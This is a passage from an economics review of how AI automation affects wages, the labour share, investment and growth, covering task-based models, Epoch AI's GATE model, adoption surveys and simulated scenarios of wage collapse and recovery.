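Acemoglu and Restrepo say that this force may not be strong enough. It works only if people are better than machines at new tasks when those tasks first appear, and if firms can choose which technology to develop. If capital is cheap and automating tasks is much easier than creating them, their model can end in full automation. Even if automation and the creation of new tasks stay in balance, a lasting fall in the cost of automation leaves labour with a smaller share of income than before. In the illustrative simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation and about 40 per cent if there are no new tasks.

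#### Are new tasks really new?

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. For example, the US government's database of occupations lists "teach theories of economics" as one task, but it consists of recalling the theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and reading students' faces. A new course would combine the same elementary tasks. If machines can do all of them, people have no initial advantage in the new job. Tritsaris takes the opposite view, that the number of new tasks grows with research, and counts prompt engineering and the production of artificial training data among them.

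The disagreement matters less for how a job is labelled than for whether machines can do it as soon as it appears. A machine that can do each part of a job can't always do the whole, because someone has to plan the work and notice when it is going wrong. Korinek and Suh would count planning as one more elementary task, but then the claim that nothing is new depends on machines learning to plan in unfamiliar settings. In Farboodi and colleagues' framework, a new task has no data of its own, so people start with an advantage and lose it as they do the task and data builds up. If new tasks arrive slowly, machines may have enough data from similar work to do them at once, but if they arrive quickly, even the most similar existing tasks are too recent to have much data.

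Jones and Tonetti raise a different objection, that with weak links a longer list of tasks can make the economy poorer. If a firm's two workers divide their time equally among n tasks, and the aggregator is a sum over tasks instead of an average, output is proportional to n^(1/(σ−1)). If σ is 2, going from two tasks to three raises output by half. If σ is 0.5, output falls by 56 per cent, because the same two workers must spread their time over a third essential task.

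Jones and Tonetti prefer to add new procedures for existing tasks. A firm uses whichever procedure is cheapest, so a new one works like an increase in ψₖ or ψₗ and can't reduce output. They also explored a model in which new goods bring new tasks, and found that it made many of the same predictions but was much more complicated.

Their objection is strong against models in which the list of tasks only gets longer. It is weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, which keeps the length of the list fixed by retiring an old task for each new one. Replacing a task with one that people do better raises output even when all tasks are essential. A steady supply of work in which people begin with an advantage over machines therefore protects the labour share in this model, and Korinek and Suh's objection is the more serious one here.

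### Three long-run cases

All these models end in one of three ways:

- Some tasks are never automated, so m settles below 1. This happens if society reserves work for people, if machine productivity has a ceiling in some tasks, or if new tasks keep pace with automation.
- All tasks are automated only in the limit, so m approaches 1 but is below it at every date. This happens with a long tail of hard tasks, and in the data model with fixed capital and either weak links or spillovers.
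- All tasks are automated by a finite date, when m reaches 1. This happens if difficulty has an upper bound that technology reaches, and it can happen in the data model when people invest.

The last two cases have very different effects on growth, because with weak links even a few human tasks can limit total output. But we may not be able to tell from the history of automation which case an economy is in. In the table, four economies start with 39 per cent of tasks left to people, and all automate about 1 per cent of those tasks in the first year. The upper-bound column uses Korinek and Suh's formula with β at 2 and a finishing date 200 years away. The data column uses the slowing path with η at 0.2.

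| Years from start | A fifth of tasks never automated | Data-driven, fixed capital | Long tail, x = 1% | Upper bound, reached in year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 20 | 33% | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| 100 | 22% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| 200 | 20% | 23% | 5% | 0% |
| 500 | 20% | 18% | 0.3% | 0% |

After 20 years the paths are within 2 percentage points of each other, a gap much smaller than the error in any real measure of m. After 200 years people still have more work in the data-driven economy, which is heading for full automation, than in the economy that never reaches it. The speed of automation may therefore matter more than its limit for anyone alive today.

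### What AI can do and what firms use it for

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which resembles Korinek and Suh's index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models' abilities in work relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. It also reports that the November 2026 update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, still finds exponential gains in some abilities.

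Doubling every four months is eightfold growth a year. If task length measured difficulty in general, about 6 per cent of the remaining tasks in the long tail of the Moore's law example would be automated each year, instead of 1 per cent. But software is a small part of the economy, and a firm that needs the right answer nearly every time can't use a system that succeeds half the time unless its answers are easy to check.

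Progress has also been uneven. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which lets developers train models by trial and error on a huge scale. This pattern looks a lot like a data-rich core with weak links to everything else, though it could also be an early stage of broader progress.

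Firms' use of AI has grown much more slowly than the time horizons. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. When the question covered only the production of goods and services, the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau extended the question to any business function, and the new wording raised the figure to about 18 per cent. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to the Census series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7 per cent over the six most recent surveys (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

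These figures do not estimate m, because a firm that used a chatbot once to polish an email counts the same as one that has automated its accounting. Employment is a better guide to how much work has moved, and the reported effect on employment is small. Tabarrok reports that in the survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent said it had increased employment and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. However, most of those businesses did not use AI. If only users reported a change, about a quarter of them did, split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

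*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found much wider use of AI but similarly small effects. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

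## Can investment keep wages rising as the frontier advances?

The speed of automation matters for wages because machines take time to build. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation eventually lowers wages as capital becomes scarce. But scarce capital earns a high return, which encourages people to build more. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the path of wages as a race between automation, which makes labour more abundant, and investment, which makes it scarce again.

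### How automation attracts investment

In their model, a single household owns all the capital and decides how much of each year's output to consume and how much to invest. Capital loses 10 per cent of its value a year to wear, and the household is impatient enough to want another 4 per cent before it will put off any consumption. Capital therefore stops growing when its return, r, falls to 14 per cent. Above that, the household invests, and its consumption grows by half of the excess:

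growth of consumption = (r − 14%) ÷ 2.

The divisor, 2, measures how strongly the household prefers steady consumption. With a larger divisor, the household would be less willing to give up consumption now for more later.

The economy starts with 60.8 per cent of tasks automated, 4.6 units of capital per worker, σ at 0.5 and A at 0.5. By the wage formula, a worker earns 1.40 units of output a year. The return on capital, r, is 16 per cent, and labour receives 66 per cent of income. If technology automates one more percentage point of tasks and nobody invests, r rises to about 17 per cent and the wage falls by 0.7 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in capital raises the wage by about 0.7 per cent, so capital has to grow by roughly 1 per cent to make up the loss.

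If capital is fixed, wages in this economy peak when 58 per cent of tasks are automated. The economy is already just past that point, so further automation raises wages only if people invest.

Keeping wages steady takes much more investment once most tasks are automated. With the same capital and 80 per cent of tasks automated, automating one more percentage point of tasks lowers the wage by about 9 per cent, and capital has to grow by 6 per cent to restore it. If automation were advancing by 8 percentage points a year at that stage, as in the fastest of the simulations below, holding the wage steady would require investing about 95 per cent of output.

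### The lowest and highest possible wages

Korinek and Suh put limits on the wage without predicting exactly how much people will invest. The lower limit is the wage if capital never grows. The upper limit is the wage if capital adjusts immediately to every advance in automation, so that r is always 14 per cent. The figures below follow from their formulas and parameters.

| Share automated (m) | Wage if capital never grows | Wage if capital adjusts at once | Capital per worker this takes |
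|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.20 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 4.16 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1,134 | 8,908 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unlimited |

The upper limit rises so fast because r stays at 14 per cent, which leaves all the savings from automation to workers. Workers are also the only ones who can do the remaining tasks, each of which is now combined with an enormous amount of machine work.

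At full automation the two limits meet. An extra unit of capital can then do everything an extra worker can, so each adds A, or 0.5, to output, however much capital there already is. Automating the last 1 per cent of tasks therefore replaces a wage that could reach 1,134 with one fixed at 0.50. In practice no economy would get near 1,134, because it would first need over 1,900 times its starting capital.

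The paper presents the lower limit on the wage as valid for any household that plans ahead, which seems too strong. A household that strongly prefers steady consumption and expects to be far richer after full automation might spend more now and let its machines wear out. Capital would then shrink, and the wage could fall below the limit. This does not happen with the paper's parameters, under which capital grows quickly in the years before full automation.

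### Three long-run cases

Suppose next that automation takes over a constant proportion, x, of people's remaining tasks each year, as it does when there is a long tail of hard tasks. Whether wages keep rising depends on how x compares with how fast capital can grow.

In the table of limits, going from 80 to 90 per cent automation halves the human tasks and takes about four times as much capital. So with σ at 0.5, if the share of human tasks shrinks at rate x, capital must grow at about 2x to keep its return steady. For other values of σ below 1, the rate is x/(1−σ). But capital growth is limited. When machines do nearly everything, each unit of capital produces about A, or half a unit of output a year, so the return on capital, r, can't exceed 50 per cent. The household's rule then gives a maximum growth rate of (50% − 14%) ÷ 2 = 18 per cent a year.

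Long-run wage growth is 1/σ times the difference between output growth and x, the same equation as in the fixed-capital economy.

If x is at most 9 per cent, capital can grow at 2x. Output grows at the same rate, and so do wages, since 2 × (2x − x) = 2x. In this range, faster automation speeds up wage growth. Between 9 and 18 per cent, capital and output grow at their maximum of 18 per cent and wages grow at 2 × (18% − x), so faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18 per cent, the frontier advances faster than capital can grow. Workers then compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage falls to A and stays there.

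| Automation rate (x) | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 4% | 8% | 8% | 23% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0 |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | 0 |
| 20% | 18% | None (wage ends at A) | 0 |

The main text of the March 2024 version of the paper gives one as the limit of the labour share in the middle case. The limit should be zero, because wages grow more slowly than output, and the algebra in the paper's appendix also leads to zero. For the slow rates, the paper gives higher labour shares than the table, 57 per cent when x is 1 per cent and 36 per cent when x is 4 per cent. Those figures hold saving at 56 per cent of output, whereas in the table the household chooses how much to save.

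At 12 per cent annual growth, wages would double about every six years while labour's share of income fell towards zero. Someone who looked only at the labour share would wrongly conclude that workers were doing very badly.

### Four simulated futures

In the simulations, the automation rate can also change over time.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
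| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst, then a long tail | A large block goes within a few years, the rest slowly | Collapse early, start to recover around year 9 |

In the 20-year scenario, the automation rate x starts at 5 per cent, passes 9 per cent in about year 9 and 18 per cent in about year 14. The long-run cases assume a constant x, so they are only a rough guide here, but these dates fit well with Korinek and Suh's finding that the labour share starts to fall rapidly after about year 14.

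In the 5-year scenario, x is 20 per cent from the beginning, so capital can never keep up. With the starting capital, labour stops being scarce once machines can do 82 per cent of tasks, which happens in the third year. The wage ends 64 per cent below its starting level, while output growth settles at 18 per cent a year.

The burst produces a similar collapse, but some tasks always remain for people. Labour becomes scarce again when capital per worker exceeds m/(1−m). If people keep 5 per cent of tasks (m = 0.95), the threshold is 19 units. Capital per worker that starts at 4.6 units and grows at 18 per cent a year would reach it in eight or nine years. Wages then rise again as capital grows and automation continues at a slower pace. A collapse in wages therefore wouldn't prove that human work had permanently lost its value, but workers would have to live on a third of their former pay for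 eight or nine years.

In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government could avoid the collapse by slowing automation. They consider a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible in the long run. The planner does nothing until about year 14 and then holds x at 9 per cent, and wages keep growing exponentially. This reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output that full automation would have allowed. By then, automating everything and sharing out the proceeds would sacrifice far less output, if the government could get the owners of capital to agree.

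None of these scenarios is a forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is meant for forecasting, so it covers only 2026 to 2030 and includes the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

### Who does the saving?

The growth limit of 18 per cent assumes that households save a very large share of their income. Investment is about a quarter of output at the start of the business-as-usual scenario, but 56 per cent in the long run once machines do everything. If people kept investing only a quarter of output, capital could grow by no more than 2.5 per cent a year, because each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, of which 0.125 would be invested, and loses 0.1 to wear. Wages would then stop growing in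 the long run at an automation rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 18 per cent. A rate of 4 per cent, which gives rapid wage growth in the table above, would eventually make wages collapse.

Saving might even fall as automation advances. *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, replaces the single household with overlapping generations. People work and save when young and live on their savings when old. New capital therefore comes out of wages, so when wages fall, there is less money to build machines.

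In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas explains how an early boom in this model can turn into a decline. The economy makes two goods. Machines and software produce "corn", which stands for everything people can automate, while "prayers" stand for personal services that need a human. Some workers can write software and others can only provide services. At first, software lasts only one period. Then technology improves and software lasts longer.

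When software stays useful for years, a programmer's work is worth more. At first, pay in software rises, people save more, capital grows and output goes up. But as the stock of software builds up, firms need fewer programmers. Once a chess program can beat every human player, for example, there is little reason to pay anyone to write a better one. Programmers who lose their jobs move into services and push down wages there too. The young then earn less and save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with.

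In one of the paper's simulations, people save a small part of their income and the fraction of software that survives from one period to the next rises from 0 to 0.7. National income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then settles 4.2 per cent below its starting level. By then the capital stock has fallen by 65 per cent and wages by 25 per cent, even though the economy has more software. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement in technology leaves people permanently better off.

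The same thing can happen in the task model. Suppose people in Korinek and Suh's starting economy save a third of their wages but spend all their capital income. Their saving is just enough to maintain 4.6 units of capital per worker, with output at 2.14. If machines can suddenly do every task, output jumps to 2.80, but the wage drops from 1.40 to 0.50, and a third of that can maintain only about 1.6 units of capital. As the machines wear out, output falls to about 1.3, almost 40 per cent below its level before automation. The single household avoids this because it also saves from its capital income, and saves more when the return is high.

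*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda) reaches a similar result with only one sector. More productive robots can, after a generation, lower total output and even the robots' own output. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that in some versions of its model, small improvements in productivity harm future generations while large ones help them. Harm is also more likely when saving is low and when buyers can easily replace goods that need people with goods that don't. Policies that move income between generations can make everyone better off.

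In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff criticises Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework for leaving out this impoverishment of later generations. The criticism also applies to Korinek and Suh, whose household lives forever and so has no later generations to impoverish. But Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink in practice, because each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds plenty of time to react. A public fund that owned capital and reinvested part of its income would break the link between wages and saving. Real owners of capital also reinvest some of their profits. The serious danger is probably that investment will grow too slowly to keep up with automation, which would lower wages even if the economy didn't shrink.

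The owners of capital might also save too much. In his own model, Imas assumes that workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners only 20 per cent, because the owners already have most of what they want. If the labour share falls from 60 to 5 per cent and nobody invests the owners' savings, output drops by 48 per cent for lack of demand. Allowing for investment doesn't prevent this if interest rates can't fall far enough to make it worthwhile. Imas regards this as an extreme case too, since rich people have so far kept finding new things to buy. The problem can't arise in Korinek and Suh's model, because the household always invests what it doesn't consume.

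Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) use the overlapping-generations approach to study the loss of junior work, a problem Catalini and colleagues also raise. In their model, young workers choose between higher wages now and experience that benefits them later, so automating junior tasks may leave people with fewer skills, however much they save.

### The wage when computers can do all essential work

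Investment can keep wages rising forever only if some essential tasks always remain for people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the case where none remain, computing power grows without limit, and some work is not essential. A worker's wage then comes to equal the value of the computing power needed to replace them, as in his result for a fixed amount of computing power.

He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more of that work or values it ever more highly. His examples include growing food, producing energy and delivering goods. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can grow without more of it and without its price soaring. Arts and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges might be supplementary.

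Computers eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one such task, its output would stay fixed while the output of everything else grew with computing power, and its price would rise until firms found it profitable to use computers there too. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages still can't grow forever. They keep these jobs because they are paid less than the computing power needed to do the work would cost, and firms would automate the jobs if wages rose above that cost.

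Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, wages level off, and the labour share tends to zero. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, which might rise to 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. Eight billion people would therefore still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of their machines. If machine computing power doubled every two years, it would catch up in 33 to 46 years, and after that the labour share would roughly halve every two years. This calculation is very loose because a computer may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

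Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If a small group of workers set up a zone without AI and produced things as they did before, they would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy they can't gain by moving there, so they must earn at least as much outside it.

This result is more encouraging than the wage collapses in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but the two are compatible. The economy "before AI" in the proof has no computing power, and labour is its only input. Korinek and Suh's model has the same wage floor, but wages collapse to it from a much higher level, which workers reached with the help of capital. If the people in the zone needed tractors or land, they would have to match the prices paid in the AI economy, and their wages could fall below the old level.

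The path to this outcome depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when a computer becomes as cheap as a worker. Total wages then rise throughout, although pay for people with a particular skill can fall for a while as they move out of tasks that computers are taking over. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for the right software, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable then take a sudden pay cut, because they are no longer the only ones who can do something everyone needs. The collapses in Korinek and Suh's model are of this second kind, because technology sets the frontier there.

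### When people have to build the machines

An average wage can hide large differences between workers. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Once the frontier passes that task, the worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. If some workers can always do tasks beyond the frontier, their wages may grow without limit, but their number keeps shrinking and everyone else's pay collapses.

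Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, get diverging wages from a different source: it takes people to make AI. Their model has no capital or saving. It divides workers into three groups:

- Replaceable workers, such as routine programmers and translators, do work that AI can also do. Some of them can help to produce AI, for example by checking its output.
- AI builders, such as engineers and researchers, can work either in AI production or in the rest of the economy, and AI can't replace them in either.
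- Other workers, such as nurses and managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

Workers whom AI can replace can't earn more than it costs to have AI do the same job, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Workers who build AI gain both because the rest of the economy produces more with AI and because the AI sector competes to hire them. Other workers' wages rise in proportion to output.

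The paper's main illustration has three groups of equal size that are equally important in production, with replaceable workers and builders contributing equally to AI. Working through its formulas gives the following results:

| | Before AI | AI has taken over all the replaceable work | AI is six times more productive again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Wage of replaceable workers | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
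| Wage of AI builders | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Wage of other workers | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

During the takeover, replaceable workers lose 45 per cent of their pay although output rises by 10 per cent. Once they have all moved into AI production, they again receive a constant share of output and their wages begin to recover. But their wages only return to their original level when AI is about ten times as productive as when firms first adopted it, and by then the builders earn three times as much as they do. If replaceable workers can't help to make AI, their wages never recover.

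Retraining does not narrow the pay gap between builders and replaceable workers during the takeover. When more people become builders, builders' pay falls, which makes AI cheaper and lowers replaceable workers' pay by the same proportion. Those who retrain still gain because they move into the better-paid group. Jackson and Kanik show that a tax on builders could compensate replaceable workers and leave both groups better off than before. The tax rate needed to keep replaceable workers at their old wage rises at first but can fall later as output grows. If a single company controls AI, it charges more, which slows adoption and limits the fall in replaceable workers' wages but also reduces output.

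The builders' gains depend on the assumption that AI can't build AI. If it could, the builders would be replaceable too. While it can't, a rush to invest in AI may raise the pay of the few people who can build it before adding many machines.

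## What happens when capital is slow to build, specialised or short of raw materials?

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy can invest more than half of its output in new machines without driving up their price, use any machine for any automated task, and never run short of raw materials. Real economies face limits on all three. Expanding capital quickly makes each new machine more expensive, which slows growth but doesn't stop it. Machines that suit only one kind of task delay the gains from automation until people have built enough of them. A raw material in fixed supply can end growth altogether.

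### From investment to digital workers

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a model of the world economy from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested. Each year from 2025, a single imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better chips and software, to maximise the long-run well-being of an average household.

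"Effective compute" is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, adjusted for software quality. Better chip designs increase it only when people buy new chips, whereas better software also makes the chips already in use more productive. The planner uses some effective compute to train AI models and the rest to run them.

In GATE, the tasks AI can do depend on how much computation is used to train it. The model starts with 10 per cent of tasks automated and a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The automated share, m, begins to rise at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15 per cent of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 3 × 10³⁶. An AI model trained with up to 300 times less computation can make up the difference by computing for longer on each problem.

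Running the models supplies "digital workers". Matching one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a year in the easiest task and 10²⁴ in the hardest. The 10²⁸ operations a year available at the start could therefore do the work of ten trillion people in the easiest task, but of only 10,000 in the hardest. GATE combines human and digital work across all tasks, with σ at about 0.6, into a total called effective labour (E here). Output is then

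Y = A · E^0.65 · K^0.35,

where K is capital other than computing hardware.

### The cost of building quickly

Chip factories take about two years to build and need specialised machines and materials. Making many more chips at short notice therefore sharply raises the cost of each one, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the model. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

total cost = C/(χ·a) · [ (1 + a·i/C)^χ − 1 ].

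C is the value of the existing hardware at current prices, and i is the value of the hardware added in a year, before adjustment costs. The exponent χ sets how steeply the cost rises as i grows, and a, measured in years, sets how large i must be relative to C before the rise becomes serious. The defaults for computing hardware are χ = 4 and a = 2. For ordinary capital, χ = 2 and a = 1, so the formula simplifies to i + i²/(2K), where K replaces C.

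| New capital in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost per $1 of ordinary capital | Cost per $1 of computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| 200% | $2.00 | $39.00 |

GATE assumes that 30 per cent of computing hardware fails or becomes obsolete each year, so even keeping the stock constant costs $2.31 per dollar of hardware. Expanding it by 70 per cent means adding 100 per cent, at ten times the normal price. (Erdil and colleagues write that someone who spent the value of the whole ordinary capital stock on new capital in one year would lose about 70 per cent of the money. Their formula gives a loss of 27 per cent, so they may have confused the part lost with the part kept.)

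Some evidence supports the two-year timescale. A study of 635 chip factories found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 is closer to a guess. Erdil and colleagues chose it because the supply chain for chips looks harder to expand than ordinary capital, but they cite no direct estimate.

They suggest that users try severe adjustment costs, or a breakthrough in chipmaking that lowers them, but they report no results for either. We can roughly estimate the effects by putting their formula into Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where each year a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output, 10 per cent of capital wears out and people invest 56 per cent of output.

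| Adjustment costs on all capital | χ | a | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18% |
| GATE's default for ordinary capital | 2 | 1 | 15% |
| Lowest in GATE's range for computing hardware | 3 | 1 | 13% |
| GATE's default for computing hardware | 4 | 2 | 7% |
| Highest in GATE's range for computing hardware | 5 | 4 | 1.5% |

Growth continues forever in every row, but at very different rates. The costs also lower the rate of automation needed to make wages collapse. With capital growing by 7 per cent a year instead of 18, wages eventually collapse if people lose more than 7 per cent of their remaining tasks each year.

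Adjustment costs matter much less when automation is slow. If people lose 1 per cent of their remaining tasks a year, capital has to grow by only 2 per cent, and GATE's adjustment costs for ordinary capital make investment about 6 per cent more expensive. Output is slightly lower than it would be without these costs, but it grows at the same rate.

Better software raises effective compute without incurring the costs. In GATE, software initially improves by 70 per cent a year. Even with 30 per cent of chips wearing out, effective compute would grow by about 40 per cent in the first year if nobody bought new chips.

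### A forecast of 23 per cent growth

With GATE's default values, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027. The recent average is about 3 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. Epoch AI stresses that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts.

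The path to 23 per cent begins with a $25 trillion investment in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, which did not happen. The planner invests this much because it knows that AI will one day do all the work for which people now earn roughly $50 trillion a year. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. The Stargate project, one of the largest AI investments announced since, is worth $500 billion in total, or 2 per cent of what the planner spends in 2025.

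Firms have not reported anything like the predicted boom either. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on productivity and expected only a small one.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap in spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model's planner knows how much computing power full automation will take and collects all the benefits, while a real company knows neither how far AI will go nor how much of the gain it could keep. Adjustment costs of the size GATE assumes can't explain the gap, since the planner pays them and still spends $25 trillion, so either the true costs are steeper or companies doubt the returns.

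Two outside economists, Seth Benzell, a co-author of *Robots Are Us*, and Andrey Fradkin, raised other objections to the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Both put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Output would have to rise at that rate on average across the world economy, including people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. They also found little justification for the curve that turns computing power into automated tasks, and doubted that one value of σ could describe every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

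Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, admired the model's treatment of technology but called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He asked for the reasoning behind the formula. He also suspected that many of the model's predictions might be fragile, because σ stays fixed while the way people and AI work together is likely to change. For example, an AI that now does routine work for an expert might later supervise the expert. He wanted to see how investment taxes and subsidies would alter the planner's path.

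Potlogea and Ho answer the general charge of over-optimism by adding three frictions:

- The planner counts only a tenth of the money spent on research as effective, to reflect the benefits that spill over to others.
- Investors see an even chance that automation will never get past 30 per cent of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

In the default version, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. With all three frictions, growth is 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. It still passes 30 per cent around full automation. Potlogea and Ho are reluctant to add more frictions, because anyone can keep adding them until a model produces the answer they want. That is a fair worry, but leaving frictions out also affects the answer. The three additions do not cover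 the adjustment costs Golub asked about or the time firms take to adopt a new technology.

They also note that some AI researchers find GATE's predictions too conservative. The model leaves out technical progress outside computing, and in it AI cannot improve its own software explosively without a much larger economy.

### Hardware that fits only one kind of task

A bakery can't turn its ovens into delivery vans when driving becomes automatable. Economists call such capital "putty-clay", because investors can choose its form freely before they invest but can't change it afterwards. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that each machine can do only the task it was built for, and that it can't be built until that task becomes automatable.

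These limits on capital make no difference while automation is slow and steady, because a little new investment is enough to equip each newly automated task. They matter when AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks at once, before the hardware for them exists. Korinek and Suh suggest the rapid rise of large language models as a possible example.

Consider again the economy with three units of capital per worker, σ at 0.5 and half of all tasks automated. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do another 20 per cent of tasks, but only with computing hardware. Their model then gives these results, with output, the wage and the returns in multiples of A:

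| Computing hardware per worker | Older capital per worker | Output | Wage | Return on computing hardware | Return on older capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 4.29 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.59 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4.84 | 2.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 3.52 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The first unit of hardware earns nine times as much as older capital because it replaces a worker, so all new investment goes into hardware. As hardware builds up, it replaces workers in the newly automatable tasks and the wage falls. At 0.67 units, no workers are left in those tasks. More hardware then makes the remaining human work scarcer, so the wage recovers, while the return on hardware drops steeply. At 1.2 units, hardware earns no more than other capital, and from then on people invest in both.

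If the older machines could switch to the new tasks, output would jump from 3 to 3.95 at once and the wage would fall from 2.25 to 1.40. With specialised hardware, output rises only as fast as people can build the new machines, but the wage never falls below 1.65. Specialisation therefore delays growth and limits the fall in the wage, but only temporarily, since both economies have the same output and wage once each has 4.2 units of capital in total.

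Very high returns on chips are therefore a poor guide to later returns. Korinek and Suh expect the excess returns to disappear as hardware accumulates, although they accept that this may take a long time. Steep adjustment costs would make it take longer. Korinek and Suh also treat firms' investment in reorganising work around a new technology as specialised capital. This investment is closely related to the lock-in costs in Tritsaris's model, since a firm can't easily repurpose a reorganisation.

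### A resource that nobody can make

People can eventually build more chips, robots and power stations, but they cannot make more land or more of a mineral. Another of Korinek and Suh's extensions adds a fixed amount, M, of such a resource:

Y = A · (output of all tasks combined)^0.9 · M^0.1.

The owners of the resource receive 10 per cent of income. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each period, so some always remain. In their business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever without the resource, but with it they peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital.

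The reason is that every new machine has to share the same resource with all the others. Once machines do nearly everything, the return to capital is

r = 0.9 · A · [ M/(K+L) ]^0.1.

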